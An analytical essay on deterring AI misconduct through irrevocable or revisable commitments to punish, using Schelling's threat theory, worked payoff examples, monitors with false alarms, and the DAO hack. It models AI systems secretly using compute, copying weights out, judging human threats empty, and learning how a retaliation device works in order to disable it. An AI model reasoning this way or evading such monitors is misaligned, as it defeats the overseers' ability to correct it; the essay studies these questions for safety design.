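# Irrevocable and revisable commitments to punish AI systems

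## Threats, commitments and two meanings of "irrevocable"

Humans who develop or oversee an AI system may try to keep it from misbehaving by promising to punish it if it does. An irrevocable commitment to punish is one that nobody, including its maker, can cancel. A revisable commitment is one that somebody can change or cancel by following a stated procedure or accepting a stated penalty. If humans can cancel the punishment, the system may expect them to, and then the promise will not deter it. If they cannot, they have to carry it out even after a false alarm, or when circumstances have changed since they made the promise.

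Most of the theory of threats and commitments comes from the study of wars, strikes and bargains, and above all from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about nuclear strategy in the 1950s and 1960s. His examples are states, motorists and house buyers. His reasoning applies to an AI system only if the system can keep track of what it stands to lose and cares about not losing it, and whether today's systems do is an open empirical question. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling compared threatening someone who fails this test to telling a new puppy that you will beat it to death if it wets the floor. The target doesn't have to be perfectly rational. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on how states might deter one another's AI projects, the last of seven conditions for deterrence is only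 that the target responds to costs and benefits well enough for them to affect its decisions.

### What could count as a sanction

A sanction, or punishment, is a loss that humans impose on an AI system after misconduct. The candidates are fairly mundane:

- restriction, which takes away tools, permissions or network access
- suspension, which stops the system from running while its developer keeps the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
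- retraining, which alters the weights so that the system behaves differently and perhaps wants different things
- loss of resources, such as computing time or money that the system controlled
- deletion, which destroys the weights and every copy of them

How much each of these punishments hurts a system depends on what the system cares about. Deletion doesn't hurt a system that is indifferent to its own survival. A week's suspension could hurt a good deal if the system cares about finishing a job, and retraining might be the worst punishment on the list for a system that wants to keep its present goals.

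### Why a target may not believe a threat

Schelling (1980) gives the standard definition of a threat in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. To threaten someone is to claim that you will do something if they misbehave, even though you would plainly rather not do it when the time comes. Telling a trespasser that you will shoot is a threat, whereas telling him that you will call the police is only a warning in Schelling's terms, because you would want to call them anyway.

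Some statements about what humans will do to a misbehaving AI system are warnings in this sense. If the system has become dangerous, its developer will want to shut it down whatever anyone promised, and the system has good reason to expect this. The hard cases are those where, after the offence, humans would rather carry on as before because the system is useful, customers depend on it, and the harm is already done.

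Suppose an AI system stands to gain g = 10 from some misconduct, such as quietly using computing power that its operator allotted to another project. If humans punish it, it loses L = 40, and they lose c = 5 in services and staff time. After the offence, the humans would lose 5 by punishing the system and would not recover the computing power, so they let the offence pass. The system can foresee this before it acts, conclude that it will keep its 10 and lose nothing, and go ahead.

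Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a person who makes a threat "has no incentive to carry it out either before the event or after." But if he thinks the threat might succeed, he has a reason to bind himself beforehand, because he never has to carry out a threat that succeeds.

One reply is that humans would punish to deter later misconduct. Schelling allows that a party can point to the long-run value of carrying out a threat, which makes its later threats believable. If the humans would lose more than 5 through future misconduct by letting one AI system off, then punishing is worth it to them, and the threat needs no further support. I think this reply is good where many systems, or many copies of one system, can observe what happened to the offender. It is much weaker for a single system whose misconduct would be a one-off, or where nobody else would learn of the outcome.

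Schelling argues that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener badly, or more than it hurts the target. In his example, I threaten to blow my brains out over your new suit unless you hand me the last slice of toast. You will decide by whether you believe I have arranged to have to do it, just as you would if I had threatened you with scrambled eggs. So c has no direct effect on what the AI system stands to lose, but a large c gives the system grounds to doubt that the humans will carry out the punishment.

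### How likely does punishment have to be?

It doesn't have to be certain. Let p be the probability that humans in fact punish misconduct. If the system complies, it gets 0. If it misbehaves, it gains 10 for sure and loses 40 with probability p, so misconduct is worth 10 − 40p to it on average. With p at 0.1, that comes to 6, and misconduct pays. With p at 0.3 it comes to −2, and misconduct doesn't. The break-even point is 0.25. In general, the threat deters when

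p × L > g

and with these numbers p has to be above 0.25.

Schelling derived the same condition in different notation. He set the target's payoff at 0 for complying, 1 for defying without punishment, and −X for defying and being punished. The threat then works when the probability of punishment exceeds 1/(1 + X). X is measured from the payoff for compliance, whereas L is measured from the payoff for unpunished misconduct. In this example a punished system's payoff is 10 − 40 = −30, or −3 when the gain from misconduct is scaled to 1. So X is 3, and the threshold is again 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25.

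He also had a reason to prefer a probability below 1. The punisher loses nothing when a threat succeeds and a lot when it fails, and a threat of any size can fail because the target misunderstood it or the punisher misjudged what the target wanted. A punisher who is certain to act loses c = 5 after each such failure, while one who acts with probability 0.3 loses 1.5 on average. Schelling concluded that the punisher should pick the lowest probability that still deters. That is right if the punisher knows the threshold, which seems optimistic for an AI system. If the gain from misconduct, g, turns out to be 20 instead of 10, the threshold doubles to 0.5, and a 0.3 probability of punishment would not deter the system. Schelling noted that when targets differ in this way, a higher probability of punishment is more likely to succeed, so humans who are unsure about g have some reason to aim well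 above 0.25.

None of this justifies vague threats. Schelling insisted that, as a rule, one must threaten that one *will* act, not that one *may*. Saying "may" admits that one can still decide, and it invites the target to guess what one will prefer when the time comes. A lottery that punishes with probability 0.3, and that humans cannot influence after the offence, commits the developer to that probability. If the developer only "reserves the right" to suspend the system, the system must estimate the probability itself, and the backward reasoning above pushes that estimate towards zero.

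### Commitment, credibility and assurance

A commitment is a step someone takes now that makes a later action certain or more likely, or leaves them worse off if they don't take it. Schelling's examples fall into a few types, and each has a plausible counterpart for AI. One can remove the option of backing down, like a driver going too fast to stop. A developer could do this by installing software that cuts off a system's computing power when a monitor detects misconduct, with no override. One can also pass the decision to somebody with a motive to carry it out, like a motorist whose insurance company will sue to protect its reputation. For an AI system, that might be a regulator whose standing depends on enforcement. Or one can attach a penalty to one's own failure to act.

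A bond that the developer forfeits by failing to punish must be larger than the cost of punishing. If punishing costs 5 and the bond is 4, the developer will forfeit the bond rather than punish. The AI system can see this, so the bond doesn't deter it. With a bond of 6, the developer loses less by punishing. Schelling works through a game of this kind in which the penalty must exceed 2, and points out that a smaller one would be a loss that the player imposed on himself.

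A threat is credible when the target expects the punisher to carry it out, so even a sincere punisher can lack credibility. MIRI's essay divides credibility into capability and will, and an AI system could doubt either. It might think that humans cannot find all of its copies, or that they can but won't bother. The system also has to know about the commitment and understand it. Schelling called a binding declaration a "needless surrender of flexibility" if the other side cannot see that it binds. An automatic punishment that the AI system has never heard of, or cannot check, fits that description.

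A threat also needs an assurance that a target that complies won't be punished. Schelling observed that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it carries the implicit addition that if you stop, I won't. In one of his games, the target gets 5 if it defies and goes unpunished, 1 if it defies and is punished, 4 if it complies and goes unpunished, and 0 if it complies and is punished anyway. Without the assurance, even a perfectly credible threat fails, because the target gets 1 by defying and 0 by complying. The condition p × L > g assumes that compliant systems are never punished. If humans sometimes punish them too, the probability of punishment for defiance must exceed the probability of punishment for compliance by more than 0.25 in this game.

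The same device can strengthen the threat while weakening the assurance. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) makes this point about states that hand military decisions to machines. Automation may make a threat more believable, but it may also ruin any attempt to reassure the adversary if nobody can easily reverse the decision, or if the adversary is unsure whether anybody can.

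Assurances are easier to give for deterrence than for compellence, Schelling's terms for keeping someone from starting something and for making someone act. "Don't copy your weights to an outside server" is a deterrent demand. Humans can announce it and wait, and each day that the system complies and isn't punished confirms the assurance. "Bring back the copies you made" is a compellent demand. It needs a deadline, and the system has to trust that handing over the copies won't lead to another demand.

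### Two meanings of "irrevocable"

People call a punishment irrevocable for two quite different reasons. They may mean that nobody can cancel the decision to punish, or that nobody can undo the punishment afterwards. A death sentence is a familiar case where the two come apart. Nobody can undo an execution, but a governor with the power of pardon can cancel it until the last minute. It helps to keep "irrevocable" for the decision and to call a sanction reversible or irreversible. The two properties combine freely:

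| | Humans can undo the sanction | Humans cannot undo the sanction |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody can cancel the decision** | Automatic suspension: software stops the system when a monitor detects misconduct, and the weights stay in storage | Automatic deletion: the same kind of software destroys every copy of the weights |
| **Humans can cancel the decision** | Discretionary suspension: a review board decides after each incident whether to stop the system, and the weights stay in storage | Discretionary deletion: the board decides whether to destroy the weights, and can change its mind until it acts |

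Roughly speaking, whether the system believes the threat depends on the row, and how bad a mistake is depends on the column. If the monitor was wrong, a developer can restart a suspended system, though without recovering the lost time, but it cannot restart a deleted one. Automatic suspension may well combine a believable threat with mistakes that can be partly undone. But if humans can restart the system whenever they like, the system may expect them to do it early. Suppose that the loss of 40 comes from a full year's suspension and builds up evenly over the year. A system that expects its developer to restart it after two months expects to lose less than 7, so misconduct worth 10 is worthwhile even though the suspension itself was certain. The length of the suspension therefore has to be at least partly beyond human control too, or the developer regains the freedom it gave up at the start.

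A different weakness of discretionary deletion is that a board will probably hesitate over it more than over suspension, because the board knows it cannot undo a deletion. Suppose the system would lose 80 from deletion and L = 40 from suspension, but puts the chance that the board follows through at 0.1 for deletion and 0.3 for suspension. The expected loss is then 8 for deletion and 12 for suspension, so only suspension deters misconduct worth 10. Schelling said something similar about threats in general, that a threat is too large only if its size makes it less credible.

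Automatic deletion is the only cell that is irrevocable in both senses, and it is also the hardest to build. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies AI agents that commit to forgetting information. It relies on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer chip that can isolate a program, let outsiders verify which code is running, and destroy the program's secrets after it has run once. The paper is about forgetting, not punishment, and it notes that researchers have demonstrated attacks on this hardware. Similar technology might one day make the deletion of weights automatic and checkable, but it would not delete copies stored elsewhere.

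### Degrees of revisability

The rows of the table make the decision look like a yes-or-no matter, but commitments can be more or less hard to cancel.

At one end, humans can announce a punishment and then cancel it without penalty. The backward reasoning applies most strongly here, and p depends only on the humans' habits and concern for their reputation.

Humans can cancel other commitments at a cost. Economists have studied these mostly in bargaining. Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, modelled two people dividing a cake, who each first claim a share and can later back down at a cost. Under certain assumptions about those costs, the game has a single equilibrium, and a player's share in it rises with her marginal cost of backing down, so she benefits from a commitment that is harder to revoke even though she can still revoke it.

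Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, has a simpler version that shows how large the effect can be. If the two claims add up to more than the whole, each player either sticks to her claim or accepts what the other has left her, and accepting lowers her payoff by k for every unit she gives up. If both stick, both get nothing. When k is 1 for both players, the first player's share in equilibrium can lie anywhere between one third and two thirds. When her k is 3 and the other's is 1, her share lies between 0.6 and 0.8. In these equilibria the claims are compatible from the start, so the penalty for backing down, like a successful threat, affects the outcome without ever being imposed.

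For punishment, a bond works fully or not at all if the AI system knows c, as with the bonds of 4 and 6. But suppose the AI system doesn't know that punishing costs the humans 5, and thinks any cost from 0 to 40 is equally likely. With a bond of 12, it then expects punishment if the cost is below 12, which has a probability of 0.3, and that is enough to deter it. Making the threat more expensive to cancel raises p, and humans can stop once p is comfortably above the threshold. The bargaining literature offers some support for stopping there. Calabuig and colleagues (2004) studied a seller who can commit herself while bargaining with a buyer under an uncertain deadline. They found that her commitment has value however easily she can revoke it, and that costly delays arise only when revoking is expensive enough.

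Sometimes only another party can cancel a commitment. Schelling's examples are an agent whose instructions are hard or impossible to change, and an American executive negotiating under a law that Congress won't reconvene in time to amend. Whether such a commitment is firmer than one with a price for backing out depends on who the other party is. Suppose the developer's bond of 6 goes to an outside firm if the developer fails to punish. After an offence, the developer would rather punish, at a cost of 5, than lose the bond, so the firm expects to receive nothing. Both do better if the developer pays the firm 1 to cancel the bond. An AI system that foresees this deal will ignore the bond. Schelling saw the same flaw when a buyer bets a third party that he won't raise his offer, since the seller can pay the third party to call off the bet. His remedies were to bet with many people, so that rounding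 them all up costs too much, or with an institution whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

The most binding commitments are those that nobody can cancel. Schelling's example is the time lock on a bank vault, which protects the staff because no threat can make them open it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay about how AI systems might make commitments to one another, argues that automatic devices like this are credible partly because they are simple enough for outsiders to understand. It also acknowledges that they are inflexible when something unforeseen happens.

 

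The maker of an automatic device can also often still interfere with it. The concern in the essay is that a clever agent may have arranged in advance for the device to fail when that suits the agent, and an AI system that humans threaten has the same reason to suspect them. Somebody usually controls the power supply or knows the engineer who wrote the software. Many commitments that people describe as irrevocable are probably just very hard to cancel, and the AI system has to judge how hard.

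## The case for making retaliation unstoppable

The argument for a punishment that humans cannot call off has four steps:

1. After an AI system has misbehaved, punishing it costs the humans something and doesn't undo the harm.
2. Humans who are free to let the system off will therefore let it off.
3. A capable system can work this out before it acts, so the threat doesn't deter it.
4. Humans can therefore deter a capable system only if they have made themselves unable to let it off.

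This reasoning is backward induction, which means working out what the person making the last decision in a sequence will prefer, then reasoning back to the first decision. In the running example, the system can therefore take its gain of 10 without expecting punishment. Now suppose that software nobody can override suspends the system whenever a monitor detects misconduct, and that the monitor does so with probability d = 0.9. Misconduct then has an expected value of 10 − 0.9 × 40 = −26 to the system. The suspension is no harsher than before, but the system can no longer expect anyone to waive it.

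### How well the steps hold up

The obvious objection to the second step is reputation, and even a small effect on other systems' behaviour can make punishment worthwhile. Suppose the humans lose computing power worth 10 with each offence and save 5 by letting one offender off. If their leniency leads other systems to commit, on average, more than half an extra offence between them, the humans lose more than they save. The philosopher David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, mentions staking one's reputation as a way to arrange in advance that retaliation will be worth carrying out.

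But reputation can fail over a whole series of dealings if both sides know which one is last. Suppose they know there will be exactly ten opportunities for misconduct. At the tenth, the humans have no reputation left to protect, so they will relent. Punishing at the ninth therefore can't affect the tenth, so they will relent at the ninth too, and so on back to the first. The economist Reinhard Selten described this unravelling in 1978, using the example of a chain store that faces one local competitor after another. People rarely know which occasion is the last, so repeated dealings can often still sustain punishment. But reputation helps least in the AI cases that worry people most, where there may be no later occasion because the system expects its misconduct to put it beyond human reach.

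The claim that free humans will relent is also uncertain. People punish even when it leaves them worse off, out of anger, on principle, or because the law requires it. A company with customers waiting for the service to come back is probably not very vengeful, but a public prosecutor might be.

To recognize an empty threat, a system needs only a rough idea of what its developer will want next week. A less capable system might take the threat at face value or overestimate how vindictive humans are, in which case the threat would work by luck. It would be unwise to count on this as systems improve.

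The last step is the weakest, because "only" is too strong. The threat deters whenever p is above 0.25. If a review board lets off two of every three offenders the monitor detects, p = 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, and the threat still deters misconduct. So the argument shows that p must exceed g/L, and an unstoppable device is one way to achieve that. The conclusion comes closer to being true as the gain from misconduct grows. If the system stands to gain 30 instead of 10, p has to exceed 0.75, so the board must let off fewer than one detected offender in six.

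### Could rational humans simply keep their word?

The rational-choice philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that retaliating can be rational even after deterrence has failed. If he was right, humans wouldn't need a device to guarantee that they retaliate. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) lays out his reasoning. A rational agent does whatever best serves its aims, and intending to retaliate may serve them best because the intention deters. But nobody can rationally intend to do something they know will be irrational when the time comes. Gauthier concluded that since the intention is rational, the retaliation must be too, as long as the circumstances are those the agent had allowed for.

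The philosopher Mark Vorobej argued in the opposite direction. Before the offence, the most useful disposition is to retaliate, but afterwards it is not to. Someone who always adopts the most useful disposition will therefore drop the retaliatory one just when it is supposed to operate, and anyone who foresees this can't sincerely form the intention to retaliate. Lewis drew no inference in either direction, because forming an intention and later acting on it are different acts, so the first can be right and the second wrong.

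Gauthier later gave up much of his position. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994) he proposed that it is rational to carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Assurances often meet this condition. For example, if you help a neighbour with his harvest because he helped with yours, you are better off than if you had both worked alone. Carrying out a threat that has failed to deter normally doesn't meet it. In the running example, humans who punish the offender lose 10 to the offence and 5 to the punishment, when they would have lost only the 10 without the threat.

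Gauthier did defend carrying out some threats, by treating them as parts of a policy. Suppose a developer runs twenty systems and expects six offences if it has no policy of punishment, for a loss of 60. With a policy, it expects to lose 20 from two offences and 10 from two punishments. Each time a threat fails, the developer can carry it out and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. But if each punishment caused a loss of 100 instead of 5, perhaps because hospitals depend on the system, a single one would outweigh everything the policy had saved. Gauthier called threats of this kind apocalyptic and concluded that a rational agent cannot sincerely make them.

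This retreat seems to help the case for unstoppable devices. If rational people can't sincerely threaten to do something that would badly harm themselves, they have to leave the retaliation to something that doesn't deliberate. Gauthier had no objection to that. In a puzzle he discusses, a rich donor will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink a mildly harmful toxin the next morning. Gauthier thought it would be rational to have yourself tied to a couch under a vial with a time lock, if that convinced the donor and nothing less unpleasant would. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour thought Gauthier's original calculations made sense only if a prior commitment guaranteed that the retaliator would act. So the philosophers disagree about whether willpower can replace a device, and much less about whether a device would work.

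### Is it permissible to build one?

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, is the classic treatment of the moral question. He described what he called a Special Deterrent Situation, which has four features:

- A defender can probably prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence only by really intending to inflict a harmful sanction on innocent people.
- The intention would very likely work.
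- The harm from the sanction is about as large as the harm from the offence, or smaller.
- If the offence happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to apply the sanction.

Kavka's main example is a nation that deters nuclear attack by intending to destroy its attacker's cities. He argued that it can be right to form this intention even though it would be wrong to act on it. He also argued that a person who is both rational and good can't form the intention, because such a person can't intend to do what they see conclusive reason not to do. He concluded that it might therefore be right for a good person to try to become a worse one.

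A machine programmed to retaliate offers a way around the last two problems, because its builder doesn't have to intend the wrongful act or become someone who would commit it. Kavka notes that strategists had considered giving control of the sanction either to such machines or to people with a strong wish to punish. He distinguishes deliberately risking a death, as when you drive dangerously fast to get a sick passenger to hospital, from risking that you will later kill deliberately, as when a mild young man joins a violent gang. The builder seems more like the driver, but still has to justify the risk, and that depends on how likely the threat is to fail and how bad the result would be.

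Lewis accepted Kavka's reasoning but thought that the paradox had nothing to do with nuclear deterrence as the United States actually practised it. It probably has little to do with most sanctions on AI systems either. A year's suspension would annoy customers, but there is no conclusive moral reason against it. The paradox would apply if shutting down a system cut off services that people need to stay alive, or if AI systems had moral standing and the software deleted copies that had taken no part in the offence.

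In *The Doomsday Machine* (1980), the legal philosopher Larry Alexander imagined a machine that, after public warning, automatically detects and punishes wrongdoing, perhaps far more severely than the offence deserves. Anyone who knows about the machine can avoid punishment by leaving other people alone. Roughly for this reason, Alexander questioned whether the usual requirement that punishment be proportionate to the crime applies to measures meant to prevent crime.

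Warren Quinn (1985), in *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish*, used the example of automatic devices to justify ordinary punishment. He held that punishment is fundamentally a practice of making threats in self-protection. He reasoned that if you may surround your house with a fence that injures people who climb it, you may also set up a device that injures attackers after the attack, provided that they had warning. And if you may use such a device, people who carry out the same threat by hand don't violate the offender's rights either.

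Kavka and Lewis give reason to doubt the final inference, since on their view a right to make the threat doesn't include a right to carry it out. If they are correct, it could be permissible to install a device that does something no person should do directly, which is either a strong argument for such devices or a reason to be suspicious of them.

Other critics reject the self-defence justification of punishment altogether. David Boonin objected that it would also justify punishing innocent people and punishing disproportionately, and that it leaves no room for excuses. Cogley (2017), in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, replies that a suitable version of the theory avoids these results. The objection about excuses is more pressing for an automatic device, because nobody hears excuses before the device acts.

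Another dispute bears on reputation. Quinn denied that self-protection could justify punishing an aggressor solely to deter others, because this would use the aggressor as a means. Otsuka (1996), in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, disagrees. On Quinn's view, if a copy of a model had rights, it would be objectionable for a developer to suspend it purely to deter the other copies. If AI systems have no rights, only the harm to people counts, and a retaliation device is much easier to justify.

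### Leaving something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling described a substitute for certainty, the threat that leaves something to chance. The person making it creates a danger that something bad will happen whether or not he wants it by then, rather than promising to punish. Two countries in a crisis can do this by moving their forces close together, since an accident or a nervous local commander might then start a war that neither government chose.

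Suppose an AI system gains 1 a day from misconduct that takes ten days, and each day the misconduct continues there is a 5% chance that software suspends the system, which would be a loss of 40. Each day of misconduct then carries an expected loss of 0.05 × 40 = 2, which exceeds the gain of 1, so the system does better not to start. If it has already started, it does better to stop, whichever day it is. A certain punishment triggered on the first day gives the system no such reason to stop, because stopping would not undo the punishment.

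The risk is also easier for humans to accept. They lose 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 a day on average, whereas they lose 5 if they deliberately decide to suspend the system. But they would still rather remove the risk, so it has to come from something outside their control. That might be the software, or several independent bodies that can each suspend the system, such as a regulator, a court and the company that owns the data centre. A developer can then honestly say that it doesn't know what these bodies will do.

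A threat like this is weak against brief misconduct. If the system can take the whole 10 in one day, it faces an average loss of 2, so it goes ahead.

### Convincing the system that there is no off switch

A retaliation device can't deter an AI system that doesn't know about it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but hasn't yet announced it when an American general sends his bombers to attack. Humans also have to convince the AI system that they haven't kept a way of stopping the device. This is much harder than telling it about the device, because they have to show that something doesn't exist.

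Humans can deter the system without proving that the device has no hidden off switch. Suppose the system thinks that humans would always use such a switch, and that without one the device punishes whenever the monitor detects misconduct, which happens with probability 0.9. If the system thinks there is a 70% chance of a hidden switch, it estimates the probability of punishment, p, at 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, which is still enough to deter it. But if the gain from misconduct is 30 instead of 10, the system has to be more than 83% sure that there is no switch to be deterred.

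It is hard to convince an AI system that retaliation is unstoppable, because humans have a strong incentive to lie about it. They do best if the system believes they can't stop the device when in fact they can, and a capable system will realise this. Kavka's nuclear power decides against bluffing because it fears that leaks or espionage would expose the bluff. A developer has similar reason to worry, particularly if its AI systems write and review the code in which it would have to hide the off switch.

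Inspection helps only up to a point, because even trusted hardware of the kind Schlegel and Sun rely on can't show that nobody will cut the power or that nobody has kept a spare copy of the weights to restart after a deletion. Humans could let the system examine everything, including the building and the staff. But learning how the device works would also help the system disable it, so a punishment that is fully transparent to its target may not stay unstoppable for long.

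### The DAO

Ethereum provides a real test of code that its promoters described as unstoppable. It is a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers at once, and it also runs programs called smart contracts. These are supposed to execute exactly as written, with no third party able to interfere. In the spring of 2016, investors put about 150 million dollars' worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, into The DAO, an investment fund that consisted of a smart contract and had no managers in the usual sense. Under the fund's terms, the code took priority over any description of it.

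In June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in the contract to move about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund, into an account he controlled. No one could cancel the transfer from inside the contract, but the same code also prevented the attacker from withdrawing the money for about four weeks. Ethereum's developers used that time to write a new version of the network's software, with a special change to the ledger that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. On 20 July most of the network switched to the new version. A minority refused and kept the old ledger going under the name Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept his ether.

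So nobody acting alone could stop the code, but a majority of the people who ran it could if they agreed that enough was at stake. They didn't always agree. In November 2017 a user destroyed a piece of shared code that several hundred Ethereum wallets depended on, which froze about half a million ether. The owners asked for a similar rescue but never got one.

An AI system that faces an "unstoppable" punishment could infer from these cases that humans are most likely to find a way around the device when the punishment would do them great harm too, which is when they most need the device, according to the backward-induction argument. Small punishments are less likely to be reversed, because hardly anybody will organise to reverse them. Punishments that take effect quickly are also harder to stop. The DAO's investors recovered their money only because the code made the attacker wait, whereas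 software that deletes a system's weights within seconds would leave nobody time to rewrite the rules.

### What certainty of punishment can't fix

No AI-safety author seems to have defended fully irrevocable punishment of AI systems. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, comes fairly close. The paper recommends that humans preserve their ability to impose costs on AI, ensure that misaligned systems face reliable sanctions, and build commitment devices while they can still halt the move to more capable, independent AI. But these devices would bind the AI to future terms, and humans can keep the power to punish without giving up the option not to use it.

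The paper also finds that even certain retaliation may not leave humans as well off as they were before AI. Mohseni models humans and AI as bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. If the AI neither needs humans nor cares about them, humans can end up at least as well off as before only when the loss they can impose on the AI, as a fraction of what it could produce, exceeds the share of resources that humans need.

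Suppose the AI can produce 100 and humans can impose a loss of 40, so the fraction is 0.4. If AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands, humans need a share of only 0.2 in Mohseni's model, so they have enough leverage. If the AI's output rises to 1,000 and nothing else changes, the fraction falls to 0.04, which is far too little. The same problem arises in the running example, where L is fixed at 40 and the monitor detects nine offences in ten. No commitment device can then deter misconduct worth more than 36, and even perfect detection would raise that limit only to 40.

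Mohseni assumes that this leverage shrinks but doesn't derive it. In the model, harm counts relative to the AI's output, so leverage shrinks if capability grows faster than the harm humans can do. But a year's suspension also takes more from a more productive system, so L could grow along with g for as long as humans can suspend the system. The assumption looks much more plausible if a more capable system can keep copies where humans can't reach them, since a suspension then takes away only part of what it has.

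Retaliation is also limited by how often monitors catch offenders. In a separate result, Mohseni considers AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Variants that leave nothing to humans take over if the probability of catching them, multiplied by the fraction of resources they lose when caught, is less than the share that aligned variants give up. If aligned variants leave humans 20% of their resources and monitors catch 90% of offenders, taking a quarter of an offender's resources is enough to prevent a takeover. If monitors catch fewer than 20%, even taking everything isn't enough, however firmly humans have committed to it.

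## The cost of being unable to stop

Humans who give up the power to call off a punishment will eventually punish a system that has done nothing wrong. They may also have to carry out a punishment that made sense when they promised it but no longer does. And a guilty system that knows its punishment is certain has no reason to stop what it is doing.

### Punishing a harmless system

The running example has so far left out false alarms. Suppose that over some period the monitor fires with probability d = 0.9 if the system misbehaves and with probability f = 0.1 if it doesn't, and that nobody can cancel the suspension that follows. Misconduct is worth −26 to the system, as before, but compliance is now worth −0.1 × 40 = −4 instead of 0. The system still does better to comply. In general, it complies if −fL is at least g − dL, which rearranges to

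(d − f) × L ≥ g

With these numbers, the left side is 0.8 × 40 = 32, so the threat deters misconduct worth up to 32, down from 36 without false alarms.

Economists who study criminal law use the same condition. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, trace the idea to a 1986 paper by the economist I. P. L. Png and give an example. If courts convict half of all offenders and fine them 50 dollars, they deter anyone who would gain less than 25 dollars from the crime. If they also convict one innocent person in ten, an honest person can expect to pay 5 dollars, and the courts deter only people who would gain less than 20 dollars. Convicting another 1% of the innocent reduces deterrence as much as failing to convict another 1% of the guilty.

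Henrik Lando objected that this depends on the kind of mistake. Sometimes everybody knows that an offence took place and the only doubt is who committed it, which could easily happen when a developer runs many copies of one model. A copy then runs the same risk of punishment for another copy's offence whether or not it offends itself, so that risk can't affect its choice. Garoupa and Rizzolli replied that whenever a court convicts the wrong person for a crime, the offender goes free. In their example, a 10% risk of conviction for somebody else's crime comes with a fall in the chance of rightful conviction from 50% to 40%, which brings the threshold back down to 20 dollars.

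False alarms also cost the humans something directly. Unlike Schelling's punisher, a developer with an imperfect monitor has to keep carrying out a threat that works, on systems that are complying. Each time, it loses the usual c = 5 and a further h = 20 from having punished a harmless system. The expected cost in each period is

f × (c + h) = 0.1 × 25 = 2.5

and the developer pays it for as long as the system behaves well.

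The system itself loses 4 on average in each of those periods, so it has some reason to avoid any task that might set off the monitor. Legal economists have noticed the same effect in people, who may avoid useful activities if courts are likely to punish them by mistake.

### How many punishments can humans cancel?

Now suppose that somebody can call off a suspension after the monitor has fired. Let v1 be the probability that they cancel a deserved punishment, and v0 the probability that they cancel an undeserved one. An offender's risk of punishment falls from d to d(1 − v1), and a compliant system's risk falls from f to f(1 − v0). The system complies if

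[d(1 − v1) − f(1 − v0)] × L ≥ g

Suppose the humans are good at spotting false alarms and cancel 90% of the resulting punishments (v0 = 0.9). A compliant system's risk of punishment then falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Misconduct worth 10 is deterred as long as an offender's risk is at least 0.25 higher, or 0.26. That risk is 0.9 × (1 − v1), which stays above 0.26 until v1 reaches about 0.71, so the humans could let off seven of every ten offenders they catch and the system would still comply.

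The expected loss from false alarms, f(1 − v0)(c + h), drops from 2.5 to 0.25. So if the gain from misconduct is small compared with the punishment, being able to cancel it removes nine tenths of the loss from mistakes, and the humans can cancel quite carelessly without losing deterrence.

They have much less room if the stakes are higher. If the system stands to gain 30, the offender's risk has to be 0.75 higher than the compliant system's. It must then be at least 0.76, and the humans can cancel only about 16% of deserved punishments. The table gives the largest gain that the threat deters, with v0 at 0.9 wherever cancellation is possible:

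| Deserved punishments that humans cancel | Largest gain deterred | Expected cost to humans while the system complies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can cancel any punishment | 32 | 2.5 |
| 0% | 35.6 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 32 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 17.6 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 0.25 |

Humans who want to stay bound can also reduce the losses from mistakes by having the monitor fire only on stronger evidence. Suppose that this lowers f from 0.1 to 0.02 and d from 0.9 to 0.7. The threat then deters misconduct worth up to 0.68 × 40 = 27.2, and the loss from false alarms is 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 per period. This works well if g is 10, and it leaves nobody with a decision to make. But if g is 30, the threat no longer deters misconduct, although it would have with the original monitor.

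### When cancellation strengthens the threat

A way out need not weaken a threat. In the table, the threat deters more when humans can cancel punishments and use that power well than when nobody can cancel them. This is because the system compares complying with not complying, and cancelling undeserved punishments makes complying safer.

Cancellation lowers an offender's risk by d × v1 and a compliant system's risk by f × v0. It therefore strengthens deterrence whenever

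f × v0 > d × v1

With the numbers above, f × v0 is 0.09, so the condition holds if the humans cancel fewer than 10% of deserved punishments. If they cancel 5%, the threat deters misconduct worth up to 33.8. A system that stood to gain 33 would then comply, although it would have misbehaved if nobody could cancel punishments.

For review not to weaken deterrence, humans have to be at least d/f times as likely to cancel an undeserved punishment as a deserved one. Here d/f is 9, which is demanding, but a worse monitor lowers the ratio. If d is only 0.6 and f is 0.3, an unstoppable device deters misconduct worth up to 0.3 × 40 = 12, which is barely enough for the running example. Humans who cancel 90% of undeserved punishments and 40% of deserved ones would raise that to 13.2. An unreliable monitor is therefore the worst kind to connect to an unstoppable device, at least if the people who would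 otherwise review its alarms are competent.

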